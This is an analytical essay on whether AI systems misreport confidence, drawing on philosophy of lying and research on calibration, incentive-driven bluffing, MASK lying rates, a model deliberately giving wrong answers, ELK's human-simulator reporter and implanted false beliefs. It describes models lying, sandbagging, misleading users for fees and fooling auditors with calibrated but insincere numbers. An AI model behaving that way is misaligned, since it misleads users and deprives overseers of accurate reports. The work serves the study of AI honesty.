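In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of three small models to predict which questions a given model would get right. Across all questions, another model's activations often worked as well as the model's own, partly because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. To reduce the effect of this agreement, the researchers looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. There, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. A model may therefore have some private information about whether it remembers a fact. The lack of an advantage in mathematics fits Yax and colleagues' finding that models learn their accuracy in arithmetic much as an observer would.

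In both studies, other models predict whether the first model's answers are correct, but a model can report its beliefs honestly without special insight into whether they are true. A better test would have them predict the first model's internal confidence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) comes closer to this test by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's behaviour. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself, though the predictions weren't about confidence.

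Editing a model's activations can show whether an internal state influences what the model says. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) disrupted activations in Gemma 3 27B so that its stated confidence fell, then restored them at one position in the text at a time. Restoring one position brought the confidence back almost completely, restoring another brought it back partly, and restoring a neighbouring position had almost no effect.

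*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) isolated a direction in Gemma 4's activations that was specific to stated confidence. Steering the model along this direction changed how often it declined to answer, so the internal state behind the stated number affected a decision as well as the wording. Comparing ratings of the same question, as Miao and Ungar did, rules out topic as an explanation for such effects.

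These interventions used models without calibration training, so they can't show which route such training produces. A more direct experiment would identify misconceptions that a model repeatedly bets on and declines to look up, then train the model with RLCR on similar questions. Suppose its stated confidence in those misconceptions fell from 90% to 20%. If it also stopped betting on them, it had probably revised its beliefs. If it kept betting as before, it had learned to state a more accurate confidence level than the one it acted on.

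## When is false certainty or feigned doubt deception?

False certainty means stating more confidence than one has, and feigned doubt means stating less. If calibration training teaches a model to say 20% while it still bets as if it were 90% sure, the model misreports its confidence, but few people would call it a liar. A speaker can do either without trying to mislead anyone, so the size of the gap between stated and actual confidence doesn't determine whether the statement is deceptive.

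### Lying with partial beliefs

On the traditional definition, a person lies if she asserts something she believes to be false, but the definition doesn't specify how sure she must be. In *Lying and Certainty*, the philosopher Neri Marsili imagines a political leader telling a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If the leader thinks this is 75% likely to be true, he is exaggerating but not lying. If he thinks it is 75% likely to be false, he seems to be lying, although he doesn't fully believe that it is false.

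Marsili considers two ways to revise the definition. We could require the speaker to think the claim "probably false", but this would excuse someone who is only 60% sure that it is false. Or we could require only that she doesn't believe it, but this would include people with no opinion about what they are saying, such as the politician in Marsili's *Lying as a scalar phenomenon* (2014) who says that LGBT rights are central to his party without knowing what the letters stand for. Philosophers call this bullshit, and the term may also fit a chatbot that makes up an answer on which it has no view. Marsili therefore proposes that a liar must think the claim more likely to be false than true, meaning that her credence in it is below 0.5.

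Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, starts instead from what makes lying wrong, which is that a liar expects the hearer's beliefs to become less accurate if he trusts her. Krauss doesn't choose a measure of accuracy. With squared error, the expected damage is

$$\text{expected damage} = (h_1 - c)^2 - (h_0 - c)^2$$

where *h*<sub>0</sub> is the hearer's credence before the statement and *h*<sub>1</sub> is his credence afterwards. The formula uses the speaker's credence *c* because she has to judge the damage by her own lights. On Krauss's account, she lies only if the expected damage is greater than zero.

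In Krauss's example, a speaker with a credence of 0.51 in a claim asserts it to a hearer with a credence of 0.5, and she expects the hearer's credence to rise to 0.8. The expected damage is 0.29² − 0.01² ≈ 0.08. She isn't lying by Marsili's condition, because she thinks the claim slightly more likely to be true than false. Krauss thinks she is blameworthy for the same reason as a liar, since she expects to leave her hearer far too confident.

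Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, replies that this requirement misses obvious lies. Suppose Ann is certain a claim is true but tells Bob it is false, knowing he is already certain it is false. Bob's credence can't get any worse, so the expected damage is zero. If Bob had been only 90% sure, the same statement would have met the requirement. Benton also gives a case in which Ann and Bob both have a credence of 0.8 in a claim, and Ann asserts it, expecting to make Bob slightly more confident. On Krauss's account, she expects to do damage and is blameworthy, even though she is trying to tell the truth.

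A chatbot that flatters its users can do the equivalent of Ann's lie to a man whose mind is made up. If a user is certain that the Sunday ferry runs, and the chatbot agrees while believing that it doesn't, the user's belief is no less accurate than before, but the chatbot has still said something it believes to be false.

In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili replies that his own condition defines lying, while Krauss's expected damage measures how blameworthy the attempt to deceive is. He adds that a lie is a worse breach of sincerity the surer the speaker is that the claim is false. This division suits AI systems well, because researchers can calculate the gap between a system's reported confidence and its credence without knowing anything about the hearer, but they need to know what the hearer will conclude to estimate the damage.

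### "Certainly" and "I really can't tell"

Suppose one speaker has a credence of 0.7 that the ferry runs but says "It certainly runs," and another has a credence of 0.95 but says "I really can't tell."

By Marsili's condition, the speaker who says "certainly" isn't lying about the ferry, because she thinks it is more likely to run than not. Marsili discusses a similar case, in which Pablo says "It is definitely raining in Madrid" when he has no idea whether it is. He calls this guessing or bullshitting, which may be misleading but isn't a lie. On his account, words such as "definitely" and "maybe" express a degree of belief and also change how strongly the speaker commits herself to the claim. A stronger commitment can't turn a claim into a lie unless the speaker thinks the claim is probably false.

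A hedge can weaken the commitment so much that the speaker no longer asserts the claim. If Pablo is certain that it isn't raining in Madrid but says "Maybe it is raining", Marsili again calls this misleading but not a lie. If someone found out and blamed him, Pablo could reply that he had only suggested that it was raining.

"I really can't tell" is harder to excuse than "maybe" because it is most naturally a claim about the speaker. Marsili accepts that people sometimes use such words to report their own state of mind, and that his ordinary condition then applies to the report. The speaker with a credence of 0.95 knows that she can tell, so she is lying about herself, though not about the ferry. If "certainly" meant "I am certain", the speaker with a credence of 0.7 would also be lying about herself. Marsili thinks this reading is usually wrong, because it would mean that anyone who said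 "certainly" when 90% sure was lying.

Krauss's approach makes the harm depend on the hearer, as these invented figures show.

| Speaker | Hearer's credence before and after | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.7, says "certainly" | 0.5, then 0.95 | +0.02 |
| Credence 0.7, says "certainly" | 0.5, then 0.8 | −0.03 |
| Credence 0.95, says "I really can't tell" | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0 |
| Credence 0.95, says "I really can't tell" | 0.9, then 0.6 | +0.12 |

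A hearer who partly discounts "certainly" ends up better informed. A hearer with no idea about the ferry learns nothing from "I really can't tell", but one who was nearly sure of the truth may stop believing it. Krauss counts a statement as a lie only if it damages the hearer's belief in the claim asserted. If "I really can't tell" is only a claim about the speaker's own state, talking the hearer out of his belief about the ferry is a related wrong rather than a lie about the ferry. Benton's objection applies here too, since "certainly" does no damage to someone already certain that the ferry runs, however much it exaggerates the speaker's confidence.

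Deception is broader than lying. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's response as deceptive if it systematically misleads in service of an objective other than giving the user truthful information. By this definition, "certainly" and "I really can't tell" can both be deceptive without being lies about the ferry, but we would have to know whether they serve such an objective.

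### Four sources of a mismatch

An AI system that seems to misstate its confidence may, like the mistaken reporter, be honestly reporting a wrong belief. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of them, a Gemma model and a Qwen model, rated their own false answers 84% and 87% likely to be correct on average. They behaved as though they believed what they were trained to say, although a rating doesn't prove belief.

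*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that training a chatbot on human ratings passes on the raters' preference for confident answers, so it may write "certainly" out of habit, even when its internal confidence is low.

The system may also fail to sense its own state. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a narrow task about the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so stated confidence depended more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right.

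*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that four families of open models reported more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. Their confidence ratings predicted correctness worse than chance, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. Reversing the ratings would give 0.64 to 0.72, so they did contain information. This looks like lying, but a habit of sounding sure when making things up could produce the same result.

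Finally, the system may misreport its confidence because this serves a goal. Three signs together would be good evidence of this: the gap grows when the system has something to gain, it shrinks when the incentive is removed, and it misleads the hearer in the direction that the goal requires. Write *s* for average stated confidence and *c* for average credence, with 1 for answers given under the incentive and 0 for answers without it. The effect of the incentive on the gap is

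$$(s_1 - s_0) - (c_1 - c_0)$$

Suppose a shopping chatbot says it is 90% sure that a kettle will last five years when it earns credit for a sale, and 70% sure otherwise. If its credence is 0.7 in both cases, the incentive's effect on the gap between its stated confidence and its credence is 0.2. If the incentive also raises its credence to 0.9, the effect is 0, because the chatbot now holds a wrong belief and reports it honestly.

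| Source | Is there a report-credence gap? | What does an incentive do to the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | No | Nothing |
| Trained style | Yes, usually in the same direction | Little |
| Failure to sense its own state | Yes, often erratic | Little |
| Misreport that serves a goal | Yes, in the direction that helps the goal | Increases it |

It can be hard to tell whether a model is changing its style or pursuing a goal, because mentioning a reward may also hint at how the model should talk. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) notes that praising caution or confident brevity can change how often models hedge, even when the questions are equally hard. A model that hedges more after caution is praised may just be adopting the requested tone. It would be more suspicious if a shop's chatbot became surer that the shop's own kettle would last and less sure that a rival's would.

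### A model that gains by sounding sure

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) built an experiment around such an incentive. An AI agent reports high or low confidence in a task, and a user decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. The agent earns a fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. She sees the agent's results only on the tasks she delegates, and after a failure she may stop trusting the agent, which would then lose later fees.

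In one experiment, a language model played the agent and was told its true chance of success on each task. Provided the model believed what it was told, there was no need to measure its credence. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it had been told it would probably complete. False certainty was therefore common and feigned doubt was rare.

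The model's reports also changed with the incentive. The experiment varied how much the current fee mattered compared with later ones. Bluffing rose by 12 to 16 percentage points once the current fee mattered enough to justify risking a fragile reputation. The researchers also asked the model how much it expected to earn from each report. When the two amounts differed, it chose the more profitable report 95% of the time, which a habit of sounding confident wouldn't explain.

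They then gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions and let it judge its own chances. They compared its confidence when asked directly with its confidence in the game.

| Measure | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus share right | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence on right answers minus wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

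Half of the overconfidence in the game appeared without any incentive to exaggerate, so it probably came from wrong beliefs or habit. The other half appeared when the model had such an incentive. Some of this second half could still reflect a change in belief, because the researchers no longer knew the model's credence and used its ordinary stated confidence as the baseline.

To estimate the harm to users, Arghal and colleagues applied the model's behaviour in the simpler game to simulated users. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of what she would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Knowing how the model reports would have helped her only a little, since 71% of that loss came from information the reports no longer contained. Even a suspicious user can't tell good tasks from bad ones if the agent reports "high" for many of both.

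All three signs of a goal-directed misreport are present here. But the researchers assigned the model its role and fee, so the experiment shows that the model will misstate its confidence to serve a goal it has been given, not that chatbots acquire such a goal in ordinary use.

### Statements under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* also shows how models respond to incentives by comparing what they say under pressure with their answers to neutral questions. It has more than 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the kinds of pressure, including pressure to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims and write disinformation.

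*The MASK Benchmark* found that 30 widely used models lied in 20% to 60% of cases under pressure. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest. The models date from early 2025, so the rates may be different now. Some of the lies are also weak evidence of intent to deceive. A model that writes disinformation on request is following an instruction, and the person who asked for it isn't fooled, although later readers might be.

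*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* explains that the benchmark counts a statement as a lie if it differs from the model's belief and is meant to make someone believe it. Evasive answers are a separate category, and the honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies. *Smarter models lie less*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this score and argues for also reporting the share of honest answers. A model that lies in 30% of cases and evades in 60% scores 0.7, although it answers honestly in only 10%.

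The benchmark would also miss both speakers above. The one who says "certainly" with a credence of 0.7 hasn't contradicted her belief that the ferry runs, so she would probably count as honest, while the one who says "I really can't tell" would count as evasive. A test for misreported confidence has to measure how strongly the model believes a claim, not just whether it believes it.

Asad and colleagues came closer to such a test. They asked models to rate how likely each answer was to be correct, which they call belief, and how firmly the model could defend it if challenged, which they call commitment. This is much like Marsili's distinction between the two effects of "certainly". When they told Qwen3-32B, an open model, to give a false answer that seemed honest, its average belief in those answers was 0.07 and its commitment was 0.44. When they also told it to report the highest confidence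 it could justify, commitment rose to 0.85, while belief was 0.05.

The difference also appeared under neutral instructions, which didn't ask for a falsehood. A separate AI model read the reasoning and answers that Qwen and GLM-4.7-Flash gave on items from MASK and another benchmark with conflicting incentives, and flagged the answers it judged deceptive. Qwen and GLM-4.7-Flash rated the flagged answers much less likely to be true than their other answers (belief was 0.22 to 0.49 lower) but defended them almost as firmly (commitment was only 0.02 to 0.18 lower).

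This may mislead readers. Student volunteers compared pairs of deceptive answers without seeing the ratings, and in 78% of pairs they were more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. That answer may also have been better written, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

Training can increase this kind of false certainty without anyone intending it. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices, none of which mentioned confidence or asked for deception. Among the MASK items on which the model was deceptive both before and after this training, the share of high-commitment answers rose from 8% to 37%, while average belief barely changed. The added certainty is partly a trained style and partly a misreport, so one answer can involve more than one of the four sources.

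The model reports both ratings itself, so it could hide a deception by also overstating its belief. In these tests, though, a low belief rating helped identify deceptive answers, separating them from others with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.88 on the two benchmarks with conflicting incentives.

### Confidence under persuasion

A speaker who claims more certainty than she has may give way easily when someone disagrees. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) tested for a link between stated confidence and giving way, using 12 health claims and four models. Each model placed its view of a claim on a seven-point scale, stated its confidence, and then received an argument against that view. The argument's supposed source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and its evidence ranged from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial.

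For the two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, they also measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were on one point of the scale. With *H* for the entropy of those probabilities, divided by its largest possible value, they calculated

$$\text{overstatement} = \text{stated confidence} - (1 - H)$$

In Qwen, this overstatement had a correlation of 0.18 with how far the model changed its view, after controlling for the strength of the source and evidence. In Llama, that correlation was 0.04, but changes of view had a correlation of 0.19 with how much the model's entropy changed. Even the larger correlations account for less than 4% of the variation.

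The measure can also indicate an overstatement where there is none. If a model is split evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree", *H* is about 0.36, so its internal certainty is 0.64. If it then states 95% confidence, the measured overstatement is 0.31, although the model has no doubt that it agrees.

All four models barely moved on clearly false claims and yielded more on exaggerated ones. That could be a reasonable response to evidence, since an exaggerated claim deserves some correction. The experiment gave the models nothing to gain from sounding sure, so it can't show whether any overstatement was deceptive. Qi and Lerman describe the results as associations, not causal effects.

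### Is feigned uncertainty as bad as false certainty?

Models can also understate what they know. In one of Anthropic's test settings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implies that the user wants to misuse the answer. The model may be trying to prevent harm, but it appears not to know something it does know. An open refusal would withhold the answer without misrepresenting the model's knowledge. Similarly, a model can honestly decline to say how confident it is, but pretending to be unsure is dishonest.

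People tend to judge understatement more kindly than overstatement. Marsili compares two speakers with a credence of 0.75, one of whom says "certainly" and the other "perhaps". If "certainly" expresses a credence of 1 and "perhaps" expresses 0.5, both are off by 0.25, but the overstatement seems more insincere. "Perhaps" sounds prudent, whereas the speaker who says "certainly" makes a stronger commitment and breaks it.

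But creating doubt can be an effective way to manipulate someone. In another of Marsili's examples, Pietro has won a lottery and is about to post his ticket to the right address. Luca, who wants to steal the ticket, says he believes the address is wrong. He doesn't expect Pietro to believe this, but wants him to become unsure enough to go to an internet café and check, leaving the ticket behind.

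The payoffs in Arghal and colleagues' game help to compare the costs. A user should rely on an answer if its chance of being right is above some threshold *q*, which is higher when mistakes are expensive. If a speaker with credence *c* leads her to the wrong decision, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = r\,|c - q|$$

where *r* is the value of success and *c* is assumed to be accurate. Suppose the user relies on the answer after "certainly" and doesn't after "I really can't tell".

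| Threshold *q* | Credence 0.7, says "certainly" | Credence 0.95, says "I really can't tell" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.35*r* |
| 0.8 | 0.10*r* | 0.15*r* |
| 0.9 | 0.20*r* | 0.05*r* |

Feigned uncertainty is worse for the user than false certainty when a mistake would do little harm, because the user gives up an answer that was good enough. False certainty is worse when a mistake could do serious harm, as with a drug dose.

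Feigned uncertainty is also harder to discover than false confidence. A user who relies on a falsely confident answer may find out that it was wrong, and will trust the system less next time. If the system falsely says it can't do something, the user does the task another way and never learns that the system could have done it. This is a particular problem in capability tests, where a model that pretends not to know could look less capable than it is.

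In the game, though, feigning doubt about an easy task can benefit the agent only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest. Otherwise, reporting low confidence only loses the agent its fee. This may be why the model so rarely did it. A system trying to avoid work or hide an ability would have a different incentive.

### Do routine disclaimers count?

The notice "This chatbot can make mistakes" under every answer isn't feigned uncertainty, because it is a true statement about the system as a whole, not about the chatbot's confidence in any one answer. But if the chatbot writes "I'm not certain, but the ferry runs on Sundays" when its credence is 0.99, it understates its confidence in a particular claim, even if the hedge is only a habit.

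The harm depends on whether readers know about the habit. Suppose a chatbot is unsure of 20% of its answers, and hedges 99% of those and 95% of the answers it is sure of. After a hedge, the chance that it is unsure is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.99}{0.2 \times 0.99 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.21$$

A regular user would learn to ignore the hedges, so they would hardly change her beliefs. But she would also ignore a hedge when the chatbot is actually unsure. A new user might take the hedges literally and doubt answers that the chatbot is sure of.

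How much certainty a statement expresses also depends on context. Marsili points out that "This meal contains no cheese" can express a different degree of certainty in a restaurant, to someone who dislikes cheese, than in a hospital, to someone with a deadly allergy. Similarly, people could take a hedge as mere politeness in a conversation about films but as a serious warning in one about medicines.

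Disclaimers can also conceal deception. By Marsili's account, a speaker who is certain that a claim is false can say "maybe it's true" without lying. A chatbot trained never to lie in this sense could still suggest any falsehood, as long as it hedged. The problem does show up in the report-credence gap, because a "maybe" that conveys 0.5 is 0.5 away from a credence of 0.

The incentive test applies to disclaimers too. A chatbot that hedges everything equally has probably just learned to talk that way. But suppose it says "I really can't tell" when a user asks about safety faults in its maker's products, and answers plainly about a competitor's. If its internal confidence is equally high in both cases, the doubt serves the maker at the user's expense, and it would be fair to call that deception.

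## Which standard should come first for users, and which for overseers?

Users have good reason to put the world-relative standard first, since someone who asks a chatbot whether a kettle is safe wants to know about the kettle. Overseers, such as developers, auditors and regulators, are responsible for how a system behaves across many conversations. An inspector who has to decide whether the chatbot may answer such questions also wants to know about the chatbot. This gives overseers good reason to start with the belief-relative standard, though they still need the facts.

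### What a sincere mistake costs a user

A traveller can go to the harbour for the Sunday ferry or take a slower bus. The ferry saves her $20 worth of time if it runs, and a wasted trip to the harbour costs her $80 if it doesn't. If the chance that it runs is *p*, going to the harbour is worth on average

$$20p - 80(1-p)$$

dollars more than taking the bus, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. The chatbot says it is 90% sure that the ferry runs, so she expects to gain $10 and goes. The chatbot means what it says, but only 60% of the answers it is this sure of are right, so on average her choice loses $20.

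The table shows 100 such decisions by a traveller who takes each number at face value.

| Chatbot | What she does | Result compared with the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Believes 90% and says so (60 right) | Goes to the harbour 100 times | −$2,000 |
| Believes 90% but says 60% (60 right) | Always takes the bus | $0 |
| Believes 90% on 50 answers (45 right) and 30% on 50 (15 right), and says so | Goes to the harbour 50 times | +$500 |
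| Has the same accurate beliefs but always says 60% | Always takes the bus | $0 |

The insincere 60% in the second row saves her $2,000 compared with the sincere 90% in the first. Calibration, unlike honesty, guarantees that relying on answers given with confidence *s* benefits her on average whenever *s* is above her threshold. This is true for any threshold, so the same confidence levels are useful to both a traveller with time to spare and a patient asking about a drug dose.

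The guarantee means only that she won't do worse than if she had ignored the chatbot, and the last row shows that she may not do any better. To do better, she also needs the chatbot to separate its good answers from its bad ones, and honestly reporting accurate beliefs does that best. The guarantee is also an average over everybody's questions, so it may not hold for people who travel only in winter.

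A traveller who knew the sincere chatbot's record could treat its 90% as 60% and be no worse off. But most users see too few outcomes to learn its record, and the same phrase may reflect different levels of confidence on different kinds of question.

### What readers take from an answer

Users act on the confidence they read into an answer, which may match neither the model's own confidence nor its accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 301 people in the United States in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Participants read models' answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and didn't show to participants.

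With the models' ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made this worse by raising readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC on this task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

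Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To simulate a model that words its answers faithfully, they kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

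This is evidence that honest wording can help users, since the researchers matched the wording to the models' own confidence rather than to the answer key. It helped because that confidence was a fairly good guide to the facts. With a model like the sincere chatbot in the traveller's example, the same procedure would have made readers more confident in unreliable answers.

Although matched wording improved participants' estimates, it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much when someone has to pick an answer and has no better one. The traveller can take the bus, and a user at home can look things up, so the experiment probably understates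 how useful good confidence signals are. The models are now old, but the effect of length depends on how people read, which may change more slowly.

Hedging words cause further problems. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected values for 115 hedging phrases from earlier studies of how people understand them, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then calculated which values would best predict whether GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions were right.

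| Phrase | People's reading | Value that best fits GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "sure" | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| "almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The traveller would go to the harbour if she heard "almost certain" and read it as 0.92, but a chance of 0.677 is below her threshold. On a set of school mathematics problems, the human values predicted GPT-4o's right answers worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41. Fitted values raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

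The most extreme figures are doubtful. "Very likely" has exactly the same fitted value as "can" and "reasonable to assume", and "likely" has a value of zero, so GPT-4o may have used some of these phrases in only a few answers. The fitted values measure how accurate GPT-4o's answers were, although Duan and colleagues describe them as the confidence it expresses. If 36% of its "very likely" answers are right, it may be using the phrase in an unusual way, or it may be using it to express 85% confidence and be wrong about the science. The user is misled either way, but a developer would have to know which problem it was before trying to fix it.

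### Where there is no answer key

Overseers often need answers that nobody can check, such as whether a long program contains a hidden flaw or whether a plan will do harm that appears only years later. Without outcomes, they can't calculate calibration error for these answers. They could test the system on questions with known answers and assume the results carry over. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how this assumption could fail.

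They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond by operating complicated machinery in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what each plan would do and predicts what the security camera would show. People approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The predictor must have registered the tampering in some way, because it correctly predicted the misleading video. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

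Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's conclusions into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. The example below uses invented credences that the diamond is still there to show how each would answer.

| Case | Predictor's credence | Credence of a person watching | Direct translator says | Human simulator says |
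|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond plainly safe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 99% | 99% |
| Obvious theft | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| Tampering that nobody can see | 0.02 | 0.97 | 2% | 97% |

Both reporters get the same score on any measure calculated from the plain cases, so an overseer can't tell which one she has, even if its calibration there is excellent. Errors in the training answers favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 cases, the human simulator gets full marks by copying the errors, while the direct translator loses marks for answering those 10 correctly.

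Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails. They don't claim that training would produce a human simulator, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter would emerge. Their argument shows that a good record on checkable questions is weak evidence about questions that can't be checked, not that systems with good records are hiding anything.

An honest report can also be hard to produce. In *ARC's first technical report*, its announcement of the work, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person wants to know whether the diamond is in the robber's bag. Translating between the two is simple in this case but may not be in others.

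A dishonest reporter's answers could also change when the predictor's internal state changes, so an overseer can't recognise an honest reporter by that test alone. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would think possible, then answers as if it were real. Its answers would depend on the state without describing it. Overseers who edit a model's activations should therefore check that its stated confidence moves in the right direction and by about the right amount.

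Another approach, used in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023), is to look for patterns in a model's activations that point to the truth even when its output is false or misleading. But a probe trained to find these patterns using questions people can answer might learn what people would accept rather than what is true.

### What a corrected number can hide

Suppose an AI agent deletes any of a company's old files that it is at least 90% sure nobody uses. It is 95% sure that each of 100 files is unused, but only 60 of them are. If it honestly reports 95%, an auditor who checks the files before the agent runs will find 40 still in use and see that the agent is far too confident.

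Suppose the developers have trained the agent to report 60% while its credence stays at 0.95. The auditor finds that 60 of the 100 files are unused, so the report is calibrated. She concludes that the agent will delete nothing, because 60% is below its limit. But the agent acts on its credence and deletes all 100 files, so the report misled her about what the agent would do even though it was accurate about the files.

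The auditor needed the facts in both cases, because no one can tell that an honestly reported 95% is wrong without checking the files. Because the agent was honest, she also knew what it believed.

Yona and colleagues also argue that honest uncertainty becomes a safety requirement as models' outputs become more sophisticated and harder to verify, because it shows people what to check more closely.

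Their point that an AI agent also needs this awareness to decide when to search is an argument from the user's side, because the software that runs the searches is in the same position as the traveller. If the model is sincerely 90% sure but right only 60% of the time, the software will skip searches it should make.

### The case for truth as the public standard

*Truthful AI* argues that public rules should require AI systems to make true statements, or at least to avoid negligent falsehoods, and shouldn't rely on honesty alone. One reason is that a system's beliefs are hard to verify. A developer who wanted a system that could lie could design one whose beliefs nobody can read. Training could also produce such a system unintentionally, if the system earns more reward when its lies are undetectable. Regulators could certify only systems whose beliefs they can read, but this might be expensive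 and rule out many designs, so fewer developers would take part.

The other reason is that an honest system can still say whatever suits its maker, as long as it believes what it says, like the ferry company's chatbot, whose training rewarded both honesty and good news. A maker could also create such a belief on purpose and use the system only where the belief misleads customers without interfering with the system's work. If developers could switch beliefs on and off, a chatbot talking to a customer might believe that a kettle is safe, then lose that belief when the conversation ends. A rule about true statements closes this loophole because it applies whatever the system believes.

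The paper also suggests how truthfulness could give users some of the benefits of honesty. A user who suspects that an answer is misleading can ask the system whether a day of her own research would change her view much, or whether a particular firm of auditors would judge the conversation misleading. These questions are about the likely result of an investigation, which evaluators can check, rather than the system's motives. But they don't help with the vault, because if the tampering would fool the investigators too, the true answer is that they would find nothing wrong.

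*Truthful AI* recognises a similar limit. Its evaluators need to understand a subject at least as well as the system they judge. Otherwise, they must either penalise claims they can't verify, which deprives users of the system's knowledge, or accept them, which lets the system lie freely. A truth standard is therefore hardest to apply when the system knows more than its overseers, which is when they most need help. The paper proposes training methods that don't need people to judge every statement, and trusted AI systems that check untrusted ones. Both depend on progress that was not assured in 2021.

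Judging chatbots against the facts also requires a body to decide what is true, and the paper warns that political interests could capture that body and use it for propaganda or censorship. To limit this risk, the paper suggests penalising only egregious falsehoods. An honesty test doesn't need an official position on a topic such as minimum wages, because it can compare what a chatbot says about them with what the chatbot believes.

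The paper does allow for honesty tests. If evaluators can show that a system tends to be truthful and that its output always matches its apparent beliefs, they have good evidence that its rare falsehoods aren't aimed at doing harm. If they find a statement that contradicts the system's beliefs, they should worry even if the statement isn't a negligent falsehood. The paper also suggests checking whether training could have rewarded lying.

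### How the argument looks now

When *Truthful AI* appeared, it was unclear what beliefs, if any, a model like GPT-3 had. Researchers now have several internal measures to compare with a model's statements, so verifying honesty is no longer hopeless. But the measures often disagree, and lie detectors did much worse on models with verified hidden beliefs. Honesty tests are therefore much more useful to developers looking for faults in their own systems than to a regulator facing a company that wants to cheat.

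*Believe It or Not* (2025) makes the worry about convenient beliefs more concrete. It examines how deeply models believe false facts that researchers implant by training them on synthetic documents. An unmodified Llama model rated the documents on many subjects as very likely machine-written, yet training on the same documents still changed its beliefs. Trained models also rated documents on the implanted subject as more realistic than before. A maker could presumably implant false beliefs about the safety record of its kettles in the same way, and the model's ability to recognise artificial text might not prevent it.

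A model with an implanted belief and a human simulator would pass and fail opposite checks.

| System | Check against the facts | Check against its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerely believes that its maker's kettles are safe | Fails, if someone has tested the kettles | Passes |
| Says what people would accept, whatever it has worked out | Passes wherever people know the answer | Fails, if someone can read its beliefs |

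*Truthful AI* seems right to start with the facts for a rule that courts or regulators must enforce today, because an outsider can prove that a kettle is unsafe much more easily than that a chatbot knew it was. But that argument is about what to enforce on companies in general. A developer with full access to its own model has less reason to wait for perfect measures of belief, because even a rough one may reveal a problem that checking answers against known facts would miss.

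### Two numbers, open correction or separate priorities

The chatbot could serve both groups by giving two numbers, as in "I'm 90% sure, but answers like this have been right 60% of the time." The traveller could use the 60%, and an auditor could see from the difference that the chatbot is overconfident.

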